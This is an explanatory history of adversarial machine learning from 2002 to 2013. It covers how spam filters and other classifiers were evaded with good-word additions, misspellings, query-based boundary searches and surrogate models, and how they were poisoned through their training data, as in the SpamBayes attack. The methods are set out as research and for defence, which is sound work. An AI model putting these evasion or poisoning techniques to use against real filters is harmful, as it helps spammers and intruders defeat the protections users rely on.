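# Adversarial examples: their separate origins in computer security and in deep learning, and the division between the two research traditions

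## Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. It may be a spam email with a few harmless words added so that a filter lets it through, or a photograph altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program names the wrong object. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such inputs and of other attacks on systems that learn from data. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two researchers from its security side, the first important papers appeared in 2004 and were about spam filters. Deep learning researchers, who work with large neural networks, discovered the problem separately, and their results on images made it famous from 2013. They also named it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba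 and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for images with changes too small to notice. Goodfellow, who coined the term, later dropped that condition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018).

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, but it rarely works on the raw input. A program first turns an email, for example, into a list of numbers called features, written x. Each feature might record whether a certain word occurs (1) or not (0). In the notation of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), the classifier then computes a score g(x) and labels the email "legitimate" if the score is below a threshold of zero and "malicious" otherwise. The points where the label changes form the decision boundary.

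The simplest useful score is linear: g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each feature, w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. A toy spam filter might have weights of 2 for "free", 3 for "pills", −1.5 for "meeting", −2 for "agenda" and −1 for "regards", with b = −1. An email containing "free" and "pills" scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score falls to 0.5, which is still spam. Adding "regards" lowers it to −0.5, and the message goes through with its advertisement for pills intact. In the mid-2000s, Lowd and Meek, at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, got half of the blocked spam past two kinds of real statistical filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail, without any feedback from the filters.

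A training algorithm receives examples with their correct labels and sets the weights to make the loss, the total penalty for wrong answers, as small as it can. The designer chooses the family of functions the algorithm may pick from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a linear function carries over well to new data but may be too crude for an intricate problem, while a very flexible one can fit the training data but do poorly on new data.

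Neural networks are among the more flexible classifiers. A small one computes several weighted sums of the features, passes each sum through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Another such curve can turn that final sum into a score between 0 and 1, with one half as the natural threshold. A deep network stacks many such layers. The curves let the effect of one feature depend on the others. In a spam filter, for example, the word "free" can count heavily against a message that also mentions pills but hardly at all against one that mentions lunch. Image classifiers usually take pixel values as their features, produce one score for each possible class, and choose the class with the highest score.

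### The gradient

To change a classifier's answer with little effort, an attacker needs to know which features to increase and which to decrease. The gradient of the score provides this information. It lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the score falls fastest in the opposite direction.

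For a linear classifier the gradient is just w, the same at every point, so the spammer above needs only to look for the most negative weights. For a neural network it differs from input to input. Biggio and colleagues wrote it out for a network with one hidden layer:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

In this formula vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final sum. The factor δₖ(1 − δₖ) is the steepness of the unit's curve at the current input. A unit whose output is close to 0 or 1 is on a flat part of its curve and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Because the gradient changes with the input, an attacker computes it, moves the input a short step against it, recomputes it at the new point, and repeats until the score crosses the threshold. This can fail because the gradient describes only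 the immediate neighbourhood, and the steps may lead to a flat region where the score is still on the wrong side of the threshold.

Deep learning researchers already had the tools for this calculation. They train a network by using backpropagation to compute how the loss changes as the weights change. An attacker can use the same procedure to compute how the loss or the score changes as the input changes, with the weights fixed.

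### The size of a change

An attacker who may change anything can always succeed by replacing the whole input, so researchers limit the size of the change, which they measure with a perturbation norm. Suppose an attacker makes one pixel of a two-pixel image brighter by 3 levels and the other darker by 4. The L2 norm, the straight-line length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L-infinity norm, also called the max norm, is the largest single change, 4. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 7, and the L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, 2. If the attacker instead brightens one pixel by 5 and leaves the other alone, the L2 norm is still 5, but L-infinity rises to 5, L1 falls to 5 and L0 falls to 1. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm.

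The best attack also depends on the norm. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the attacker wants to lower it. With an L2 budget of 5, the best move is against the gradient, (−3, −4), which lowers the score by 25. With an L-infinity budget of 4, the attacker can change every feature by up to 4 at once, so the best move depends only on the sign of each weight. That move is (−4, −4), which lowers the score by 28.

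This matters little with two features but becomes a serious weakness with many, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts every feature by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.01 if there are ten features and by 150 if there are 150,000, about the number of values in a small colour photograph. No single value changes by more than 0.01 in either case. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its positive and negative effects on the score tend to cancel. The argument assumes that the average weight stays about the same as features are added; if m shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the shift no longer grows with the number of features.

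Norms suit images, because a slight change to every pixel leaves the picture showing the same thing. They suit other material less well. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words the attacker may alter, since the message must still make sense to its reader. PDF files are harder still, because removing content may break the file and adding content can change several features at once. Goodfellow makes a similar point about malware, where the relevant changes are those that leave the code working. In each case the attacker needs the altered object to keep its original meaning or function, and a norm only approximates that requirement, sometimes poorly.

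### The same-distribution assumption

Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. The error rate is informative about future performance only if future inputs resemble the test set. Barreno and colleagues call the usual assumption stationarity, meaning that the data the system meets later will have the same distribution as the data it learned from. Without this assumption, there would be little reason to expect a small loss on the training set to mean a small loss anywhere else. The textbook assumption is slightly stronger. It holds that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so every training and test example comes from the same source and no example depends on any other.

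An attacker violates both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker looks for unusual ones that the original source would almost never produce. They are also no longer independent, because a spammer who has found one message that gets through can send it a million times. A filter with a 1% error rate on its test set then has a 100% error rate on that spammer's mail. The 1% figure was correct, but it was an average over a population that doesn't include the spammer's messages.

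Unusual inputs also occur without an attacker. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model returned a single label, "material". His family could tell that it was fruit but were not sure it was an apple. Such accidents are as rare as the unusual photographs that cause them, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that the model gets wrong and use only those.

Retraining a system on fresh data relaxes the assumption somewhat, because the system can adapt to slow changes in the world. Barreno and colleagues point out that retraining also gives an attacker a chance to influence what the system learns by supplying some of the training examples.

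How strange adversarial examples seemed depended on a researcher's field. In spam filtering and malware detection, attackers are always adapting, and Biggio and colleagues open their paper by contrasting this with the classical setting. In image recognition, nobody was attacking the test photographs. According to Goodfellow, until about 2013 most models made so many mistakes on ordinary data that hardly anyone was interested in a few errors on contrived inputs.

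### Threat models

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model misjudges it. Both terms are still standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes adversarial examples as the product of evasion attacks.

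A classifier can be judged secure only against a specified attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which Biggio and Roli call the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Attackers have different goals. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate and gains nothing when legitimate mail is marked as spam. A saboteur may want to cause so many errors of both kinds that the owner switches the system off. In an example of Goodfellow's, someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a guarded building needs the camera to identify them as a particular person who has access, not just as anyone else. An attacker's capability includes the limits described on the previous pages, such as a maximum distance from the original input, and whether the attacker has access to the training data.

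More terms describe the attacker's knowledge than any other part of a threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. "Gray-box" attacks fall between the two; for instance, the attacker may know the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. Few real attackers have white-box access, and Lowd and Meek already called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption in their work on spam filters. Researchers keep the assumption because it gives the worst case, and a defence that holds in that case does not depend on secrecy.

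Goodfellow complains that papers use the label "black-box" for quite different amounts of access. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing, since anyone who attacks an image network knows that its features are pixels and, if it tells animals apart, that it learned from pictures of animals.

That partial knowledge is often enough, because an attacker who cannot inspect the target can build a copy. The attacker collects similar data, labels it (with the target's outputs, if the target accepts queries), and trains a surrogate model on it. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to build an adversarial example and sends it to the real target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs built against one model to fool another. The toy spam filter shows why transfer can be expected. A second filter trained on different mail would not give "agenda" a weight of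 exactly −2, but the weight would very probably be negative, so adding the word would help against both filters. Transfer is not certain, and an attacker who works only from separate data is partly relying on luck. Sending the target more queries and fitting the surrogate to its outputs improves the odds.

### The puzzle of 2013

In 2013 two groups published, within months of each other, attacks that used gradients to push an input across a classifier's decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues, at universities in Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen, wanted to measure how well detectors of malicious PDF files would withstand deliberate evasion, whereas Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google or New York University, wanted to understand what neural networks learn. Vassilev and colleagues treat the discoveries as independent, and Goodfellow, who worked on the second paper, calls them concurrent.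 The two groups and their successors could not agree on whether they had found a security hole, a fact about how networks represent the world, or something that spam researchers had known for years. Biggio and Roli argue that deep learning researchers were rediscovering phenomena that the security field had largely explored before them. Goodfellow replies in effect that securing neural networks is a very different problem from securing the simpler models of the earlier work, and he regards the usual test with small perturbations as a tool for basic research that reveals little about real attackers.

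## Spam filters and the first attacks on linear classifiers, 2002 to 2006

### How a Bayesian filter scores words

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham described a simple spam filter in *A Plan for Spam*, an essay on his website. He later learned that two papers from 1998 had already described the idea, as he acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering*. The better of their filters caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham reported that his own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, but he counted only the mail he received himself.

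His filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word it computed a spam probability, s/(s + h), where s is how often the word occurs per spam message and h is twice how often it occurs per legitimate message. The doubling protects legitimate mail. No probability could fall below 0.01 or rise above 0.99, and a word the filter had never seen got 0.4. When a message arrived, the filter took the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

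P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's filter blocked a message if it calculated a spam probability above 0.9. In his mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence would have a probability of 0.9997. Words that are rare in spam, such as "though" and "tonight", counted just as strongly as evidence that a message was legitimate.

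Researchers who attacked such filters usually studied the textbook version, naive Bayes. It is called "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent within each class, spam or legitimate. Each word then multiplies the odds of spam by a fixed ratio, the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes naive Bayes a linear classifier with one weight per word. The figures below are invented, and the weights are base-2 logarithms.

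| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 16% | 1% | 16 | +4 |
| offer | 24% | 6% | 4 | +2 |
| schedule | 1% | 16% | 1/16 | −4 |
| lunch | 1% | 8% | 1/8 | −3 |
| also | 20% | 40% | 1/2 | −1 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds start even, and ignore the slight evidence from absent words. A message with "mortgage" and "offer" has odds of 16 × 4 = 64 to 1 of being spam, which is a score of 6. If the filter blocks anything above 5.5 to 1, a score of about 2.5, the spammer must lower the score by about 3.5. Adding "lunch" brings the odds down only to 8 to 1, but adding "schedule" as well brings them down to 4 to 1, and the message gets through.

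Graham thought anyone who proposed a filter should be able to say how well it would hold up against spammers who knew exactly how it worked. He argued that to get past his, they would have to make their mail look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which differs from person to person. He wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, so a message containing "Lisp" was very likely to get through his filter, but spammers had no way of knowing that. One spam advertising a web service got through by luck because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", the last a friend's name.

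### Misspellings and hidden text

Within a year spammers were designing mail to beat these filters. Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that they could either add good words or use fewer bad ones, and that in his experience neither was working. Misspelling a bad word backfired, because nobody writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, though the gap was unusually wide in his case because he often discussed spam by email. Random dictionary words were mostly neutral. Rewriting the pitch in innocent language had the best chance, but it took effort, and Graham expected the blander message to sell less.

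John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free filter POPFile, collected the tricks in a set of slides, *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003). Some spammers split a word with an HTML comment, which the mail program doesn't display, so the reader saw "millionaire" but a crude filter processed two fragments. Others set random words in white type on a white background, or spelled "M O R T G A G E" with spaces. Graham-Cumming attributed the success of the spacing trick to the difference between how people and machines match patterns. His remedy was to make the filter process a message as a mail program would, discarding what the reader can't see and rejoining the broken words. This helps against disguised bad words and hidden good ones, but not against good words that the reader can see.

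### Two attacks on POPFile

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on his own filter. He later summarised them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback from the filter. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

The second attack used feedback. According to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. Each copy also contained a web bug, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, so the sender can tell which copies arrived. He used the results to train a second, "evil" Bayesian filter, which picked out a small set of words that would get a spam message past the first filter. The evil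 filter would now be called a surrogate model trained on the target's outputs.

The words, which included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were useful against only one person. A contributor to a Python mailing-list thread, *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference there. The contributor also pointed out that a spammer would have to work out each recipient's words separately, at considerable expense. Another contributor, Skip Montanaro, suggested taking words from web pages that mention the target's address. Graham-Cumming replied in the thread (2004) that he had tried this too and found it less effective, although about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address had appeared only in legitimate mail seen by his filter.

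Blocking remote images stops the web bug. The programmer Jeff Atwood was alarmed that one Bayesian filter could defeat another, but he noted with relief in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Microsoft's Outlook Express had begun to block images from strangers.

Opinions on whether adding words to spam helped it get past filters followed commercial interest. Graham-Cumming noticed that two companies selling non-Bayesian filters said it did, while a company with a Bayesian product, and Graham himself, said it didn't. Published tests were also mixed. At a 2004 conference on email and spam, Wittel and Wu reported that adding 100 random words or 50 common ones got spam past the SpamBayes filter but not past another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that their test messages had very little header information, on which real filters rely heavily. The way a filter counted words also mattered. POPFile counts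 every repetition of a word in a message, whereas SpamBayes counts the word once, and Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an attack that exploits the difference.

People at the time called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", though most of it would now be called evasion. Research on what is now called poisoning followed soon after.

### Adversarial classification as a game

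*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest mathematically as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, in which Adversary may alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Existing methods could handle data that drift over time, but they did not allow the drift to depend on the classifier, and spam changes because of the filters.

Each player has costs and rewards. Classifier gains from right answers and loses from wrong ones. It may also incur a cost for measuring a feature, though this is close to zero in spam filtering. Adversary gains when a spam message gets through and incurs a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) for changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. The cost of a disguise is the sum of these costs. A spammer will not disguise a message if that costs more than delivery is worth. This limit represents the fact that a heavily altered advertisement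 stops selling anything.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but found the general calculation too large to be practical. They instead analysed a sequence of moves in which Classifier begins with ordinary naive Bayes, Adversary finds the best disguise against it, and Classifier adapts to that disguise. Both players know each other's costs, and Adversary knows the original filter completely but doesn't expect it to change.

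The filter's threshold follows from the scores assigned to its decisions. In the experiments, a right answer scored 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. With the −10 penalty, blocking a message has a higher expected score than delivering it only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, the threshold in the example above. Penalties of −100 and −1,000 raise the threshold to 50.5 to 1 and 500.5 to 1.

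Adversary's problem is then to

minimise Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) subject to Σᵢ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap(x)

where LO is the log-odds weight of a feature value and gap(x) is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. The authors call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. If every added word costs the same, the spammer just adds the most innocent words first. It gets harder when costs differ. Suppose the spammer in the example pays by the letter. "Lunch" lowers the score by 0.6 per letter and "schedule" by 0.5, so "lunch" looks like the better buy, but it falls short and needs "also" to finish the job. That makes nine letters, against eight for "schedule" alone. In general this is the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the weights and solved it by dynamic programming, building up the best answer from the answers to smaller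 versions of the problem.

Classifier's reply is to change the estimate of how often spam produces a given message. If A(x) is the disguise that Adversary would choose for x, then the chance of receiving x′ from a spammer is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

This includes spam that Adversary does not change, either because it already gets through or because disguising it would not be worthwhile. The message with "mortgage", "offer" and "schedule" earlier passed at 4 to 1. According to the table, only 1% of undisguised spam contains "schedule", so for every spam message that naturally has all three words, there are 99 with just the first two. Adversary would add "schedule" to all 99, making them identical to the first. The spam estimate therefore rises a hundredfold, the odds become 400 to 1, and the filter blocks the message.

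The experiments used two collections of email. One, Ling-Spam, held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam delivered and lost one for each word added, so could add up to 20 words before losing more than the delivery was worth. With the mildest penalty, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams without an attack. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer's loss depended on the number of letters added, the ordinary filter missed 477 and the adapted one 94. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the figures were 408 and 164, so this attack was less effective against the ordinary filter but harder to defend against.

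The adapted filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, and in most of the tests it blocked none. It accepts a message that looks like spam if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a spammer following the predicted strategy would have done so. A spammer who sends such an advertisement undisguised therefore gets it delivered, so the filter's recovery depends on the opponent making exactly the predicted changes.

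Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and with the heaviest penalty the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The good words the spammer used most soon became common in spam and stopped working, so the spammer dropped them, which made them good words again.

### Finding the boundary by sending messages

A real spammer can't read the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could find out by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker starts with one blocked message, one delivered message and a cost function

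a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The product's name would have a high aᵢ, for instance. The attacker doesn't need a complete copy of the filter, only a cheap message that gets through. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as learnable in this sense if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and as k-learnable if the attacker can at least get within a factor k of the lowest possible cost.

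They first considered linear classifiers with continuous features. The attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the delivered one until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval in which the flip occurs to find a point almost exactly on the decision boundary. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the label again. A shorter distance means a larger weight, so the attacker can work out the features' relative weights from these distances.

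The cost function is a weighted L1 norm, so the best attack on a linear score changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, if the L1 norm of the change is limited to 5, the best attack reduces x₂ by 5, which lowers the score by 20. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired with a polynomial number of queries.

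A word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it in small steps. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works for every filter. The attacker can still do well without knowing this. Lowd and Meek's algorithm takes a message that the filter lets through and treats it as a list of changes to the spam the attacker would ideally send. It undoes every change it can without getting the message blocked, then tries to replace two changes with one, and stops when neither step works. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would do more to get the message past the filter than the two least useful current changes combined, and the algorithm would already have made that swap.

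They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled themselves. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also has a weight for each feature but chooses the weights directly to separate the two classes. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But the median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Using a list of 1,000 common words cut this to about 25,000 and 10,000, which is still more test messages than most spammers would send to disguise one advertisement. The search also could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because no exchange of words in the body of the email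 changed the label.

### Good-word attacks

A list of words that works for many advertisements is more useful to a spammer. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, used the same mail and the same two types of filter to measure how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

Without queries, an attack's success depended on which words the attacker added. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but usually only when added by the thousand. The best method was to use public collections of ordinary English and of spam to find words that were frequent in the first and rare in the second. Against naive Bayes, Reuters news articles gave the best list, and 112 words were enough. Against maximum entropy, the Reuters list required 735 words, while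 the best list, drawn from old messages in Usenet discussion groups, required 149. An attacker without feedback would not have known which source to use.

An attacker who can query the filter first finds a message that it only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to the message one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A version that takes more queries ranks the good words by testing each against bad words of different strengths.

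| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was easier for an attacker to beat with queries. It put a great deal of weight on a few words. Adding the one word that most strongly indicated legitimate mail moved a typical blocked spam 63% of the way to passing the filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60 to 100% more words, although Lowd and Meek warned that reducing the weights much further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

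A larger spam campaign justifies more test queries. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. They doubted that adding randomness to the filter's output would help the defender, since the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. In a preliminary test, they disguised spam with good words, added it to the training data with its correct label and retrained the filters. This was an early case of what deep learning researchers would later call adversarial training. Before retraining, the attacks got between 63% and almost all of the normally blocked spam past the filters. Afterwards, both filters did about as well as if there had been no attack. But the spammer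 in this test kept using the same word lists, and Lowd and Meek said they were hoping filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new words. The endless cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game suggests that filters will need retraining for as long as people send spam.

### The attacker with a message to deliver

In all this work, the attacker has something to deliver and incurs a cost for every change to it. The cost function resembles a perturbation norm, but it measures the attacker's loss, and nobody required the changes to be hard to see. A reader who finds "schedule" and "lunch" at the bottom of a mortgage advertisement may notice that something is odd, but the spammer doesn't mind as long as the advertisement still sells. Spammers who used white type were trying to keep the added words from spoiling the pitch. The costs in the experiments were crude stand-ins for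 lost sales. Dalvi and colleagues assigned the same cost to every added word and capped the total at 20, and nobody measured how many customers a disguised message loses.

Similar attacks had already appeared outside spam. In 2002 Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues in Yokohama made artificial fingers out of gelatine, and all eleven commercial fingerprint systems they tried accepted them. The fake had to reproduce the ridges that the sensor reads, but the rest of its appearance did not matter. In the same year David Wagner and Paolo Soto, at Berkeley, described mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors, programs that monitor a computer for unusual sequences of requests to its operating system. An intruder can pad the harmful sequence with requests that have no effect, so that it resembles normal activity but still carries out the break-in. The padding serves the same purpose as the spammer's good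 words.

Wagner and Soto published at a computer security conference, but the central papers on spam appeared outside security conferences. *Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning* were both published at KDD, a leading data mining conference, and *Good Word Attacks* at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam. Dalvi and colleagues were computer scientists at the University of Washington who listed their paper under data mining, learning, pattern recognition and statistics, but not security. Lowd was a graduate student in the same department and did part of his work with Meek while visiting Microsoft Research. Graham-Cumming was a working programmer, and the programme entry for his later talk, *What Spammers Are Doing to Get Around Bayesian Filtering* (2004), lists him under the company Electric Cloud.

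## Security research on learning systems, 2006 to 2013

Around 2006 spammers began putting their advertisements inside pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter makers responded with text-recognition software and lists of fingerprints of known spam pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much like the noise in the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to block spammers' programs. Researchers trained classifiers to recognise spam pictures by their general appearance. Image spam later declined. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, think these classifiers may have helped, but pictures also required more time and bandwidth from spammers than text did.

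Biggio and Roli cite the episode as an example of a reactive arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move. Security engineers try to anticipate attackers by attacking their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they find before release. Between 2006 and 2013, researchers at Berkeley, Cagliari, Tübingen and elsewhere applied this practice to machine learning.

### A taxonomy of attacks

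In 2006 Barreno and colleagues, at Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Their main example was an intrusion detector. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated the same axes with spam.

Influence concerns whether the attacker can affect the training data, as in a causative attack, now usually called poisoning. For example, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the pitch. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and looks for mistakes the filter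 already makes. Evasion attacks in general are exploratory, including Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks.

A security violation can affect integrity or availability. In an integrity violation, something harmful gets through, such as an advertisement that reaches the inbox. In an availability violation, the system makes so many mistakes that it becomes unusable. A spammer can cause an availability violation by sending junk mail full of everyday words. Once the filter has trained on this mail, it treats those words as signs of spam and blocks ordinary messages.

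The specificity of an attack ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A firm bidding for a contract might want a mail filter to block a single message containing a rival's bid, while a vandal would be satisfied if the filter blocked any legitimate mail.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter in advance to accept a planned spam | Train the filter to block ordinary mail |
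| Exploratory | Reword a spam until it gets through | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and complaints flood the inbox |

Each of these four kinds can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes. Barreno and colleagues found few examples of exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that attackers who can't influence the training have easier ways to cause disruption.

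The 2006 paper also listed defences, which Barreno and colleagues described as speculative. A designer could penalise complicated classifiers during training (regularisation) or make the position of the decision boundary partly random. A designer could also test the system on known intrusions after each round of training, or mislead the attacker into believing the system would miss a certain intrusion and then watch for it. These measures have drawbacks. A learner with strong built-in assumptions is harder to corrupt but adapts less well to real changes, and randomness adds errors.

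In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues extended the taxonomy by adding privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential information about its training data or users. They also described the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses one procedure for altering the training data and another for altering the data that the trained system will judge. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged. The attacker's success depends on how many mistakes useful to the attacker the system makes on the altered data.

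Two attackers in the same class of the taxonomy can have very different powers, so Huang and colleagues asked designers to specify those powers too. A spammer can write any message but can add only a limited number to the training set. Someone who tampers with measurements of network traffic may be able to affect every measurement, but each only slightly. Huang and colleagues also asked designers to state what the attacker knows about the algorithm, the features and the data. They followed Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They generally assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, but thought it more reasonable to assume that the training data were secret.

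### Poisoning a spam filter

According to Huang and colleagues, real spammers mostly used exploratory integrity attacks, but the Berkeley group found causative attacks more compelling. Others had already tried to poison filters. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, in a 2004 Dalhousie University report that Graham-Cumming summarised, added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

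The attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes in 2008 did much more damage. SpamBayes first computes a raw spam score for each word w:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. The filter then moves the score towards a neutral value x, by a large amount if few messages contain the word and by a small amount if many do:

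f(w) = [s x + N(w) P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the total number of training messages containing w, and s controls how strongly the word's score is pulled towards x. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, x is 0.5 and s is 1. A rare word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0.08. If the attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the word and the filter trains on them, the score rises to 0.95. The same attack on a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages raises its score only from 0.33 to 0.35. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but as Huang and colleagues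 pointed out, an email will probably contain several rare words. An attacker who poisons all the rare words can affect almost every message.

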